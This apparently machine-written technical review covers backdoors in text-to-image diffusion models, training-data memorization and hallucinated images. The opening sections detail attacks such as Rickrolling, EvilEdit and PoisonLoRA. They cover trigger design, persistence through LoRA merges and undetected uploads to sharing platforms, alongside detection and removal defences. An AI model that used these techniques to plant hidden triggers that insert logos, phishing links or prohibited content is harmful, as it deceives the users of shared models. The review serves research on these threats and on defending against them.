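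The user may not know the trigger is in the prompt, because a malicious tool that offers to improve prompts could insert it. A filter can look for foreign letters, but this doesn't help when the trigger is an ordinary word. Reusing encoders also helps the attacker, because developers often freeze the encoder, so the backdoor doesn't have to survive further training, and because the same file can affect other products, such as image search.

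EvilEdit changes the cross-attention weights so that a trigger phrase produces the keys and values of a different concept. In Lin and colleagues' test, the phrase "beautiful dog" produced a cat. A LoRA file can also carry a backdoor in the changes it makes to such weights, even if the base model is clean.

### How the attacks compare

BackdoorDM tests nine attacks and four defences under the same conditions. Its most informative comparison covers five attacks that try to make Stable Diffusion 1.5 draw a cat in place of a dog. They are Rickrolling, EvilEdit, BadT2I (which fine-tunes the denoiser) and two attacks that misuse personalisation, a technique for teaching a model a new subject from a few photos. One of these two attacks learns only a vector for a new word, while the other fine-tunes the model. GPT-4o, a language model that can read images, judged how often the cat appeared and how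 much of the rest of the prompt the images still showed.

| Attack | Cat appears | Rest of prompt kept | Time to plant | Poisoned samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling (whole prompt) | 96.8% | 5.5% | 5 minutes | 25,600 |
| Personalisation (new word vector) | 88.7% | 30.3% | 39 minutes | 6 |
| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 85.3% | 17 seconds | 0 |
| Personalisation (fine-tuning) | 51.3% | 60.2% | 44 minutes | 6 |
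| BadT2I | 40.3% | 82.2% | 3.9 hours | 500 |

No attack did well on both measures. Rickrolling almost always produced the cat but discarded nearly everything else in the prompt, which a user would notice. EvilEdit kept most of the scene but failed to produce the cat in about four cases out of ten. The exact rates depend on how success is judged, and EvilEdit's was only 37.1% when measured with an ordinary image classifier. Backdoors that add something without contradicting the prompt were easier to plant. Two attacks that turned pictures black and white succeeded over 90% of the time.

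The newer Stable Diffusion 2.0 was harder to attack. BadT2I's success rate at replacing the dog fell to 8.3%, although Rickrolling's was still 83.7%. Lin and colleagues suggest that more varied training data made the model more resistant, but they did not test this.

The benchmark also included BiBadDiff, which mislabels training images without changing the training procedure. When used to add a small patch to each picture, it succeeded 34.1% of the time and badly damaged ordinary images. BadT2I, which does change the training procedure, added a patch to 99.6% of pictures with fewer poisoned samples. This suggests that someone who controls the training has a large advantage over someone who can only post pictures on the web.

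### Side effects when no trigger is present

A backdoored text encoder may behave less normally than the usual tests indicate. Chen and Zhu used the Rickrolling attack to plant a backdoor that made pictures black and white whenever the prompt contained a trigger. Afterwards, the model often drew pictures in colour when ordinary prompts without the trigger asked for black and white.

To measure such shifts, they compared the vectors $f(x)$ that the clean and backdoored encoders produced for the same prompt $x$:

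$$\text{drift}(x) = 1 - \cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x),\, f_{\text{backdoored}}(x)\big)$$

A value of zero means the two vectors point in the same direction. The test included 120 prompts related to the target style and 120 unrelated ones. The average drift for related prompts was 9.4 times as high as for unrelated ones with the black-and-white backdoor, 3.2 times as high with one that blurred pictures, and only 1.5 times as high with one that inserted a dog.

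The images showed the same contrast. The black-and-white backdoor made images match related prompts significantly less well (p < 0.001), while the dog backdoor caused no significant overall change (p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu report severe failures among the worst-affected dog prompts, but at the fifth percentile, the loss in text-image similarity was nearly the same for dog prompts (0.026 points) as for unrelated ones (0.023). An attack that learned only a new word vector and left the rest of the encoder unchanged also caused little drift.

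Chen and Zhu attribute the drift to a conflict in training between pulling triggered prompts towards the target and holding ordinary prompts in place. The target barely moves, but the region around it warps to fit the triggered prompts. Earlier tests missed this because they averaged over general captions, few of which mention the target style. By the same reasoning, making the encoder ignore the trigger would not repair the warped region. A repair would have to make the encoder match a clean one across many prompts, and a user who has a clean encoder could install that instead.

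### PoisonLoRA and the trade in add-ons

LoRA files circulate far more freely than full models. *Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes figures showing that users of the sharing platform Civitai trained 868,069 of them in a month. People choose a LoRA by its preview pictures, description and download count, combine it with others, and often upload the result as a new file. If the LoRA has a backdoor, they may unknowingly pass it on.

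The study's attack, PoisonLoRA, takes two forms. In the first, when an ordinary user happens to type an everyday word such as "sportswear", the model adds a company's logo or a phishing link to the image. In the second, the LoRA works as advertised, but a secret key unlocks prohibited content, and the attacker could sell that key.

A backdoor in a LoRA has to work with base models and other LoRAs that the attacker has never seen. PoisonLoRA therefore trains the backdoor to keep working when the LoRA's weights change slightly in the most damaging direction. It succeeded 87% to 97% of the time, while older attacks adapted to LoRA without this kind of training succeeded at most 7.4% of the time on the same small amount of data.

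The researchers uploaded poisoned files to Civitai and a Chinese platform, Liblib, and ran them on the platforms' own image generators. They tested only the logo and phishing attacks there, because prohibited content would have broken the platforms' rules. On Civitai, the attacks succeeded 85% to 100% of the time, depending on the poisoned LoRA. The success rate stayed at 94% or above when they switched base models, and it was still 100% after five successive merges with other LoRAs. People who compared the pictures preferred the poisoned version about as often as the original.

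The backdoor was sometimes easier to weaken or notice. In an offline test, giving a clean LoRA one and a half times the weight of the poisoned one cut the phishing attack's success from 97% to 73% when the prompt used both LoRAs' style words, and from 74% to 22% when it used only the clean LoRA's style words. With some samplers, the logo appeared in nearly a quarter of pictures whose prompts didn't contain the trigger, which might make users suspicious.

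Neither platform flagged the files. The platforms check preview images and text, and compare files to catch reposts, but they do not inspect the weights for hidden behaviour. An attacker makes the previews without the trigger, so they look harmless. However, the researchers kept their uploads private and deleted them straight after the tests, so the files were never subject to user complaints or later scans. The researchers do not claim that the files would have stayed up if they had been. Both platforms acknowledged the findings but gave no detailed plans to address them.

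### What detectors look for

One approach to detecting backdoors looks for unusual patterns while the model generates an image. *T2IShield* (2024) found that a trigger can make the attention maps of all the words in a prompt look alike, because the trigger overrides the rest of the prompt. The method measures this similarity, finds the trigger word and edits the model to treat that word as empty text. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes another detector, UFID, which generates several variations of an image and checks whether they are too similar.

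Both signs are strongest when a backdoor replaces the whole image. Lin and colleagues saw the attention pattern clearly in an attack that always returns one fixed image, but not in EvilEdit. EvilEdit swaps one object and leaves the attention for the other words almost unchanged.

A second approach is to try to recover the trigger from the model. This suits noise backdoors because their trigger is a shift in the starting noise, which a program can guess and gradually adjust until the model responds. TERD, which takes this approach, correctly sorted every clean and poisoned input for BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion in BackdoorDM's tests. Elijah, a related method that also tries to remove the backdoor, worked on BadDiffusion but had no effect on an attack with an almost invisible trigger.

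Text triggers are harder to recover. If a model's vocabulary has 50,000 entries, testing each one with ten images takes half a million images, and a two-entry trigger could be any of 2.5 billion pairs. The defender must also recognise the target. A cat in place of a dog is obvious, but a logo on a sports shirt could pass for normal output. A defender can test a known trigger or search for prompts that produce a known target. Without either, the defender has no clear sign of success to search for.

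Removing a backdoor can also ruin the model. Wei and colleagues divide removal methods into general ones, such as further fine-tuning, and ones that first recover the trigger, such as T2IShield. When Lin and colleagues applied T2IShield's repair to the five attacks in the table above, the cat disappeared every time, but accuracy on ordinary prompts also fell to zero, possibly in part because of their settings. Replacing words in the prompt with synonyms is gentler. It cut the success rate of the new-word attack by 49 points but did not stop Rickrolling, whose trigger is a single character.

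A third approach is to examine the file itself. Chen, Li and colleagues trained an existing detector, PEFTGuard, on the weights of 200 clean and 200 poisoned LoRAs. At best it was 84% accurate on new files when the target had appeared in training and 78% accurate when it had not. In both of these tests it caught every poisoned file and all its errors were false alarms, although the researchers conclude that an attacker could probably evade it by choosing a new target. Even in the more accurate test, it flagged 16 of 50 clean files. At that rate, a platform that received 868,069 clean LoRAs a month would wrongly flag about 280,000 of them, too many to check by hand.

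### Is this a real threat yet?

A sceptic might object that investigators have documented few backdoored image models in real use. In the PoisonLoRA tests, the researchers planted the files themselves, so the results show that the attack works and that two platforms were not equipped to catch it, but not that attackers are using it.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because platforms that don't inspect weights would be unlikely to find any. Users and moderators may put an unwanted logo down to chance. But the poor results of older attacks suggest that planting a durable backdoor in a LoRA takes some skill. Someone who only wants to generate prohibited content has little reason to hide it behind a trigger if they can train a private LoRA to do it. More likely motives are advertising, fraud and the sale of secret keys.

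A survey of popular LoRAs could give a first estimate of how many unsuspecting users are exposed to backdoors. A backdoor meant to catch ordinary users needs a trigger that they already type, so a platform could test each LoRA on a few thousand common words and look for logos, links or faces that the base model does not draw. This would miss backdoors triggered by a secret key, which can be any string of characters.

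## Memorization: why the training objective favours copying

Diffusion models can memorize their training images without an attacker, whereas data poisoning and backdoors usually require one. The training objective favours memorization because, on any finite dataset, the denoiser with the lowest possible loss generates only training images. Yet trained models mostly produce new images. Researchers have proposed several reasons for this but disagree about how much they explain.

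### The lowest possible loss

The loss counts only training images, so the average that the denoiser learns to predict covers those alone. Suppose there are $n$ of them, $x^{(1)}$ to $x^{(n)}$. The best possible denoiser works out how likely each one is to have produced the noisy image $x$ and uses these probabilities as weights. The score that results is the empirical score:

$$\nabla \log p_t(x) = \frac{1}{b_t^2}\Big(a_t \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)\,x^{(i)} - x\Big), \qquad w_i(x) = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\lVert x - a_t x^{(i)}\rVert^2 / 2b_t^2\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\!\big(-\lVert x - a_t x^{(j)}\rVert^2 / 2b_t^2\big)}$$

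The sum is the denoiser's estimate of the clean image. When the noise is low, nearly all the weight goes to the closest training image. As Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, sampling then amounts to looking up the nearest neighbour in the training set.

The simplest example is a dataset of two one-pixel images with the values −1 and +1. The weighted average then simplifies to

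$$\hat{x}_0 = \tanh\!\left(\frac{a_t\,x}{b_t^2}\right)$$

where $a_t$ is the signal weight, $b_t^2$ is the variance of the noise, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1 through 0. Take a noisy value of 0.1. At high noise, with a signal weight of 0.1 and a variance of 0.99, the guess is tanh(0.01), or about 0.01. The noisy value barely moves the guess away from 0, the average of the two images. With a signal weight of 0.8 and a variance of 0.36, the guess is 0.22. At low noise, with a signal weight of 0.98 and a variance of 0.04, it is tanh(2.45), or about 0.985. The denoiser now treats 0.1 as a slightly damaged +1 and pulls it almost all the way there.

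Suppose the two images were drawn from a distribution in which every value between −1 and +1 is equally likely. At the low noise level, the best denoiser for that distribution would leave 0.1 roughly unchanged, because 0.1 is as likely as any other value in the range. The denoiser with the lowest training loss moves 0.1 to +1, and a sampler that uses it always ends at −1 or +1.

Real images make the effect stronger because every pixel adds evidence. If two greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels differ by 0.2 at each pixel, a tenth of the range from black to white, adding the example's middle level of noise to one of them typically leaves odds of more than a quadrillion to one that the result came from that image rather than the other. This is why the empirical score keeps returning training images unless the dataset grows exponentially with the number of pixels. No image collection is that large,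 so a model that produces new pictures must not have reached the lowest possible loss.

### Why networks usually fall short

*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) sorts the proposed explanations into limited capacity, the architecture's built-in biases, and the training procedure, including the learning rate and when training stops.

The capacity explanation is that the network is too small to represent the empirical score. In the two-point example, the slope of the curve at 0 is about 2 at the middle noise level and 24 at the low one. To copy a real dataset, the network has to learn similarly steep transitions between many neighbouring images. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) found that wider networks could memorize larger datasets of small photographs and of churches. *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion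 Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for cosmological data. When the training set grew from 512 to 1,024 examples, the share of new samples rose from 34% to 100% for a smaller network, but only from 17% to 84% for a larger one. However, the effects of capacity and training time are hard to separate here, because every model had the same training budget and so made more passes over the smaller datasets.

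The architectural explanation for generalization is that many networks rely mostly on nearby pixels. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026) studies an idealized model that infers which training image each pixel came from using only the patch around it. The model can match different pixels to different images, which produces a new combination. It memorizes when the patch carries more information about the training image than the logarithm of the number of images. With 50,000 images, that threshold is about 15.6 bits, just enough to identify one of them. Patches become more informative as the noise falls, so they have to shrink for the model to keep generalizing.

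This theory predicts individual images. Given the same starting noise, the idealised model and real networks produced closely matching images on four standard datasets, with a squared correlation of about 0.9. But the match peaked after 10 to 30 passes through the data and then slowly declined, so locality describes early training better than later training.

A high learning rate, which makes each change to the weights larger, can also prevent copying. If the loss curves too sharply around its minimum, each step lands farther from the minimum than it started. For a simple parabola with a curvature of 100, this happens at any learning rate above 0.02. The minimum that corresponds to copying is typically sharp, so training with large steps cannot settle there. Marion and Wu, who helped develop this theory, found in new experiments that larger learning rates delayed copying relative to the amount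 of training and improved the images. However, the improvement appeared partway through training, and the theory describes only where training ends up.

The remaining explanation is early stopping: the network would eventually copy, but developers finish training first. This explanation has the most direct experimental support.

### The window between good images and copies

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured how long copying takes to start. They trained networks on CelebA faces, reduced to 32 by 32 greyscale pixels, and varied the training set from 128 to 32,768 images. The main network had 4 million parameters. At 40 points during training, they generated 10,000 images and measured their quality with FID.

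They also counted copies, classifying a generated image as memorized if its distance to the closest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second closest. For example, an image at distance 2 from the closest and 9 from the second closest is a copy, while one at distances 5 and 9 is not. Comparing the two distances avoids flagging a face just because it resembles many others.

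The networks reached their best quality after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the dataset. Copying began after about 300 steps per training image. Between these two times, a developer can stop training and get good images without copies:

- With 1,024 images, copying begins after about 307,000 steps, so the safe window is about 207,000 steps long.
- With 16,384 images, it begins after about 4.9 million steps, so the window is about 4.8 million steps long.

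Sixteen times as many training images therefore give a window 23 times as long. By the same arithmetic, there is no window below about 333 training images, because copying starts before the generated images are good. In one of the runs with 1,024 training images, none of the generated images were copies after 190,000 steps, which is before the limit, but 47.2% were copies after 1.62 million steps, which is past it.

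The loss followed a similar pattern. At first it was almost the same on training images and on faces outside the training set, but later it rose on the outside faces while it kept falling on the training images. The two losses separated somewhat before the first copies appeared. With 32,768 training images, they were still close after 11 million steps.

The researchers processed the whole dataset at every step, so that after a given number of steps every network had seen each of its images equally often. Copying still started later with more images, so seeing each image less often cannot be the only reason for the delay. They conclude that a larger dataset makes the empirical score itself harder to learn. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first, and the empirical score combines a smooth part, close to the true score, with a jagged part specific to the dataset. In a simplified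 network that they could solve mathematically, the time needed to learn the jagged part also grew in proportion to the number of images.

Marion and Wu's results only partly fit this conclusion. They trained on 2,048 to 16,384 images from CIFAR-10 and confirmed that the time before copying grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. But doubling the number of images processed per step halved the number of steps before copying, so the network had seen each image about the same number of times when copying began, whatever the batch size. This is expected if repetition causes copying. They used smaller batches than Bonnaire and colleagues and a different training algorithm, so the two results may not conflict, but nobody has shown exactly when repetition matters.

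The 300 steps also depend on the network's size and the training algorithm. Bonnaire and colleagues varied their network from 1 million to 16 million parameters and found that doubling its width halved both the time it took to produce good images and the time before it began copying. In a test on synthetic data, both came after far fewer steps with Adam, the training algorithm most developers use. They expect that above some dataset size, which is different for each network, copying never starts because the network lacks the capacity for it.

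### Avoiding copies is not enough

A model that outputs random noise never copies its training data, but it is useless. Marion and Wu therefore distinguish novelty, the absence of copies, from fidelity, meaning that the images look as if they came from the real data. They consider novelty largely explained for large models, because copying starts only after more training than any reasonable budget allows. They think it is still unexplained what the model learns before copying starts and why the results look good.

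*Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) says it is unresolved whether diffusion models truly generalize. Hunt and colleagues argue that most earlier theories could not accurately predict what trained networks produce once they stop copying training data.

Mathematical work by Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues supports the view that novelty and fidelity need separate explanations. They analyse very wide networks whose internal features hardly change during training. Such a network first learns how pixels vary together across the data. With much longer training, it drives its loss towards zero by fitting narrow spikes around the training images, and loses the general pattern it had learned. It starts to copy only after far longer still. In between, it generates neither realistic new images nor copies. At best, such a network matches the averages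 and correlations of the pixels, which is not enough to draw a face. The theory explains how a network can avoid copying, but real generators must do something it leaves out to produce realistic images.

Overfitting appears to be more harmful in diffusion than in ordinary prediction, where a network can fit its training data perfectly and still do well on new data. *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (2026) proves that the loss cannot be small on both the training data and the wider population unless the dataset grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that the harm increases gradually from ordinary prediction to diffusion.

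Marion and Wu also found that, on CIFAR-10, the distance between generated and real images fell, rose and then fell again as training continued. No current theory predicts this pattern, and they did not see it on ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection of photographs. On CIFAR-10, measuring the distance from unseen images instead of training images made almost no difference, so a score such as FID can be equally good for a model that creates new images and for one that copies.

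### Typical images are copied first

Developers cannot tell from an average copying time which images are at risk. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) found that models memorize typical images before unusual ones. One might expect the reverse, because a network that has learned the general pattern makes its largest remaining errors on the exceptions.

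Researchers first trained a model on 20,000 distinct artificial strings of symbols. They built the strings from nested rules, using some rules more often than others, which let them calculate exactly how typical each string was. The model reproduced the typical strings earlier. The researchers then trained a model on 10,000 CelebA faces, using labels such as "bald" and "wearing lipstick" to estimate how typical each face was. By the end of training, 29.2% of the generated images were copies, and the model had copied faces with common combinations of features first.

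Removing duplicates does not protect every image, because an image made of common parts gets some of the same reinforcement as a duplicated one. A more varied dataset helps because copying starts later in training when more of the examples are unusual.

Before the model copied whole faces, it began to overproduce common features. The researchers call this bland output "slop". Stopping training when the losses on training and unseen data diverge would generally avoid slop, but a developer who saves the model too rarely could miss that point. Smaller networks, which copy less, spent longer in the slop phase.

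This does not prove that unusual images are safe, because the researchers recorded only when each training image first appeared among a limited number of samples. A model might have stored a rare face but generate it too seldom for it to appear in such a test. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) gives some reason to suspect this. Its models, trained on 100 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, could keep training images as attractors (states towards which nearby noisy images move) after ordinary sampling had stopped producing them. With 2,000 training images, sampling no longer detected any memorization, but a direct test of the attractors still did.

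### Favouring the training images without copying them

A model can also treat its training images differently without reproducing any of them. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, call this structural memorization. They add the same amount of noise to training images and to unseen ones, and compare how well the model restores each group:

$$G = \frac{L_{\text{unseen}} - L_{\text{train}}}{L_{\text{train}}}$$

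If the average error is 10 on training images and 12 on unseen ones, the gap $G$ is 0.2. Kaiser and Kollmann found such gaps in well-performing models trained on ImageNet and CIFAR. The gap was larger with longer training, larger networks and smaller datasets.

The gap in the denoiser's performance between training images and unfamiliar ones was widest at intermediate noise levels. At very high noise, the denoiser can only produce an average image, so it does equally badly on both. At very low noise, almost the whole picture is visible, so it does equally well on both. In between, a noisy image contains enough information to identify a training image but not enough to restore an unfamiliar one.

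The model showed a related bias when generating images. Halfway through sampling, its predictions were more similar to training images than to unseen images of the same kind, and this bias grew with training. But their similarity to unseen images did not fall, so the bias does not indicate that the pictures were getting worse. Kaiser and Kollmann leave open how the bias relates to copying in finished images or to leaks of private data.

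They divided CIFAR-10 into increasingly fine classes, retrained the model with the class labels as an extra input, and found that finer classes widened the gap. This happens because the ideal denoiser, when given a label, averages only over training images with that label. This is their most important result for text-to-image models because a caption can act as an extremely fine label. If only one image in a billion has a certain caption, the ideal denoiser for that caption can return only that image. A large dataset therefore offers less protection against copying than its size suggests, just as it fails to protect a single concept from poisoning.

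### Predicting when copying stops

Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, try to predict memorization before training a model. They measure "model information", which is how much a generated image reveals about which model, and therefore which training set, produced it. Suppose four models trained on different datasets are equally likely to have produced an image. The image carries 2 bits of information if it identifies its source with certainty, and none if the models produce indistinguishable images. Model information is high for models that copy and low for models that generalize.

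The experiments used networks of four sizes, from 6.7 million to 83 million parameters, trained on between 10 and 100,000 ImageNet images. A critical dataset size was fitted for each network size, and it was larger for larger networks. Almost every output was a copy when the dataset was far below the critical size, about half were copies at a quarter of it, and none were copies just above it. When copying first stopped, the outputs were new but blurred, and they improved only as the dataset grew further.

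To test the formula, the researchers fitted it to the three smaller network sizes and predicted how the largest would behave with 250,000 images. The predictions were within 7% of the measured value for model information and within 15% for FID, and the formula correctly predicted that there would be no copies. Predicting new results is a better test than explaining known ones, although the new dataset was only two and a half times as large as the largest earlier one.

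Hunt and colleagues also use information theory, but they measure what each pixel's patch reveals about a training image during denoising. Their approach addresses why copying happens. Pai and colleagues use a method that requires no assumption about how the network works internally. However, they have to train several models for each setting, which would be very expensive for a large commercial generator, and they leave this problem to future work.

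### Overfitting, style and famous faces

A model can overfit, doing better on its training data than on new data, without memorizing particular images. In Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments, the model was already overfitting shortly before it produced its first copies. A standard check for overfitting can also miss memorization. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the loss on unseen images kept falling throughout training for every dataset size, even when the model had begun to copy. Bonnaire and colleagues saw this loss rise, perhaps because they measured it at a single, low noise level.

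The same paper defines memorization more exactly, as the change in a model's expected loss on an image that results from including that image in training. Comparing models trained with and without the image helps separate memorization from other things a model learns.

A model trained on hundreds of paintings by one artist can produce a new picture in the same style. Removing any one painting from the training data would hardly change the result, so the model has learned the style without necessarily memorizing a painting. The artist may still object, but early stopping and deduplication would not remove the style.

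The same reasoning applies to a famous face. A model trained on thousands of different photographs of a politician can draw that person in a new pose without depending on any single photograph. If it keeps returning one official portrait, with the same lighting, background and crease in the jacket, it has probably memorized that portrait. A model can both learn a person's face and memorize a particular photograph of them, especially if that photograph appears on thousands of websites. For a private person with only one photograph in the dataset, learning the face and memorizing the picture are nearly the same.

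Getting the same picture repeatedly does not prove copying either; that requires finding the original in the training set. Pham found that a model between memorization and generalization repeatedly returned "spurious" images that were not in its training set. Pham also reports a possible case in Stable Diffusion, where one prompt produced much the same picture from four different starting noises.

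### How far small experiments carry over to large models

The general trends are well supported. In experiments on faces, everyday photographs and cosmological data, more training data delayed or reduced copying, while larger networks and longer training encouraged it. Developers can reasonably expect the same trends in large models.

These numbers do not carry over to large generators. Bonnaire and colleagues processed 512 images at each step for all but the smallest datasets. Copying began at 300 steps per training image, by which point their network had trained on each face about 150,000 times. A developer with hundreds of millions of images could not come close to that many repetitions. Researchers have still extracted near-copies of training images from Stable Diffusion, although the result, taken literally, implies that large generators never copy.

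The small experiments leave out much of what makes those cases possible, because most used images without captions and datasets in which each image appeared about once. On the web, a film poster may appear thousands of times with the same few words. The network then trains on it far more often than on an average image, and the caption identifies which image to reproduce. A model can therefore copy a few images reliably even when its average rate of copying is low. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) reports that exact copying has declined in newer models trained on deduplicated data, which suggests that duplicates cause much of it. But it also studies "template" memorization in Stable Diffusion 2.0, where a model repeats the fixed parts of an image and varies the rest.

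Fine-tuning may be closer to the small experiments. Someone who trains a LoRA on 20 photographs of a friend has far fewer images than the 333 at which the safe window opened for Bonnaire and colleagues. But a LoRA starts from a model that already generates good images and makes only limited changes to the weights, so good results may come long before 100,000 steps. None of these experiments measured when copying begins in LoRA fine-tuning.

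## Hallucinated images and over-optimised rewards

An image generator can draw a hand with six fingers even if it never copies its training images. It can also learn to produce garish, repetitive pictures because a program that grades its output scores them highly. Both failures can happen without an attacker, because training optimises denoising error or the program's score. These only roughly measure what people want, so a good result on either does not guarantee a good picture.

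### What counts as a hallucination

Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, define a hallucination as a generated sample that falls where the real data has negligible density:

$$H_\epsilon = \{x : q(x) < \epsilon\}$$

Here $q$ is the density of the real data and $\epsilon$ is zero or extremely small. If a user asks for a red cup and gets an ordinary blue one, the model has failed to follow the prompt, but the picture is not a hallucination in this sense because blue cups are common. A convincing picture of a politician's arrest that never happened depicts a false event, but it isn't a hallucination either, because it could pass for a real photograph. Wei and colleagues use "hallucination" more broadly, for any output that does not match facts, instructions or reality.

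The definition depends on what counts as the real data. No photograph shows an astronaut riding a horse on the Moon, but a user who asked for that image would not call it a failure. Nobody can compute $q$ for photographs in general, so researchers train models on datasets in which every image obeys a known rule, then count how often the generated images break it.

### Samples in the gaps between clusters

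In the simplest experiment, Aithal and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers drawn from three bell curves centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. A value of 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the nearest centre, so it almost never occurs in the data. Yet some of the 100 million samples they drew from the model fell in the gaps between the curves. They call this mode interpolation, where a mode is a cluster of dense data.

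Some samples land between clusters because the network learns a smoother score than the true one. For the clean data, the true score is about −190 at 1.49 and about +190 at 1.51, so it pushes samples on either side of the midpoint hard towards the nearer cluster. The learned score pushes more weakly there. Sampling with the true score instead eliminated the samples between clusters. They also became rarer with more training data, more sampling steps or a wider gap between clusters. In a two-dimensional grid of 25 clusters, these samples appeared only between nearest neighbours.

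The next dataset contained small black-and-white images with three columns. The first could contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each with a probability of one half, so no shape ever appeared twice. About 5% of the generated images broke this rule, for example by showing two squares. These squares were solid white, whereas averaging the pixels of two training images would produce faint grey ones, so Aithal and colleagues argue that the interpolation happens in the network's internal representation. Their evidence is a two-dimensional map of one layer, on which images with two squares lie between images with one square at the top and images with one at the bottom. Such maps distort distances, so this evidence is only suggestive.

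They then trained a model only on 5,000 clear photographs of whole hands against a white background. It still drew some hands with six to eight fingers and others with too few. This weakens the common explanation that models draw bad hands because web photographs show hands small or partly hidden. However, the link to mode interpolation rests mostly on an analogy with the repeated squares.

Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, tested the role of smoothness more directly. In a similar three-cluster experiment, they penalised large network weights, which made the learned score smoother and put more samples in the gaps. They also proved a lower bound on the model's density at a distance $\delta$ from a dense region:

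$$p_\theta(x) \ge C\,\exp\!\left(-S\delta - \tfrac{L}{2}\delta^2\right)$$

$C$ is the lowest density at the region's edge, $S$ is a limit on the size of the score, and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the score changes. If both $S$ and $L$ are finite, some probability must leak into the gap. A sharper score has a larger $L$, which lowers the minimum leakage, but the bound doesn't guarantee that the actual leakage falls.

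Adding a loss term that favours a steeper score cut the share of malformed hands from 23.3% to 5.2% in a pixel-based model, but only from 19.7% to 16.5% in a latent diffusion model. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) also proposes sharpening the score between clusters, using the score's second derivative to find regions where the model is uncertain.

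### Detecting hallucinations during sampling

At every sampling step, the denoiser's output implies a guess $\hat{x}_0$ at the finished image. Aithal and colleagues noticed that this guess settles down for normal samples but keeps changing for hallucinated ones. They measure the variance of the guess over a window of $n$ steps:

$$\text{Hal}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\left(\hat{x}_0^{(t)} - \bar{x}_0\right)^2$$

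where $\bar{x}_0$ is the average guess over the window. Discarding samples with a high variance gave these results:

| Data | Hallucinations removed | Normal samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Three clusters | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of 25 clusters | 96% | 95% |
| Simple shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

For shapes, where about 5% of samples are bad, this filter would leave roughly 3 bad images in every 1,000. For hands, the researchers labelled 88 images as normal and 40 as malformed. At the rates above, about 10% of the hand images that passed the filter would still be malformed.

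The window of steps also has to suit the data. For the clusters, the useful variance came in the last 15 to 20 steps. For the shapes, the researchers used an early window, from step 850 to step 700, counting down from 1,000. They acknowledge that choosing the right steps is essential, so a developer would need labelled examples to set up the filter for a new model.

### Training on generated images

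Generated images are spreading across the web, so future models will probably train on some of them. Aithal and colleagues studied an extreme case in which each new model trained only on the previous model's output. The share of images with repeated shapes grew exponentially with each generation, because each model learned the previous one's mistakes as if they were real data. On the grid of 25 clusters, the gaps had filled in by the twentieth generation until the clusters almost merged into one.

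Discarding high-variance samples before each round slowed the decline much more than discarding samples at random. But the experiment is harsher than reality because web datasets still contain real images. Aithal and colleagues cite work in which adding generated data to real data, rather than replacing the real data, avoided collapse.

Bhosale and colleagues improved a model using its own output. They started with 90,000 pictures of playing cards, generated 15,000 more, discarded every invalid card, added the rest to the training set and retrained from scratch with their sharpened loss. Over six rounds, the share of invalid cards fell from 7.98% to 1.07%. This worked because they kept the real data and had a program that could recognise an invalid card, but no such program exists for photographs in general.

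### Cleaner pictures with the wrong number of fingers

Using more sampling steps does not always reduce counting errors. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, tested this on simple shapes, rendered household objects and real hands. With a common fast sampler, going from 25 to 100 steps reduced counting errors from 3.5% to 2.3% for shapes and from 10.0% to 8.9% for objects. For hands, counting errors rose from 13.0% to 14.6%, although the rate of blurred and deformed hands fell from 18.1% to 10.6%.

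The extra steps made the pictures cleaner without correcting the anatomy. Fu and colleagues count fingers only on hands that are clear enough, and more steps produce more such hands. Among those hands, the error rate hardly changed, from 15.8% to 16.3%. The increase in countable hands seems a simpler explanation than their suggestion that the extra steps may amplify local inconsistencies in complex images. The slow 1,000-step sampler did better, with an error rate of 11% among clear hands.

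FID is a poor guide to counting errors. It closely tracked blur and deformity, but its correlation with counting errors was positive for household objects and negative for hands. Fu and colleagues found similar trends in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, so the problem is not limited to small models. When they trained a model to generate an outline mask along with each hand, counting errors at 100 steps fell from 14.6% to 10.5%, but FID worsened from 25 to 35.

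### A rival explanation

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) explains extra limbs without relying on smoothing. In the networks it studies, the denoiser uses large areas of the image early in sampling but only patches less than about five pixels wide near the end. Parts of the image farther apart than that each become a sleeve or a trouser leg independently, regardless of how many limbs are already present.

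Like the patch model of Hunt and colleagues, the theory predicts individual images, including a trained network's three-legged trousers and three-armed tops. The typical squared correlation between predicted and actual images was again about 0.9, but fell to 0.77 for a network with attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image. Most large generators use attention, so locality probably explains less of their behaviour. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) adds that even local networks can produce copies or heavy blur, depending on other design details.

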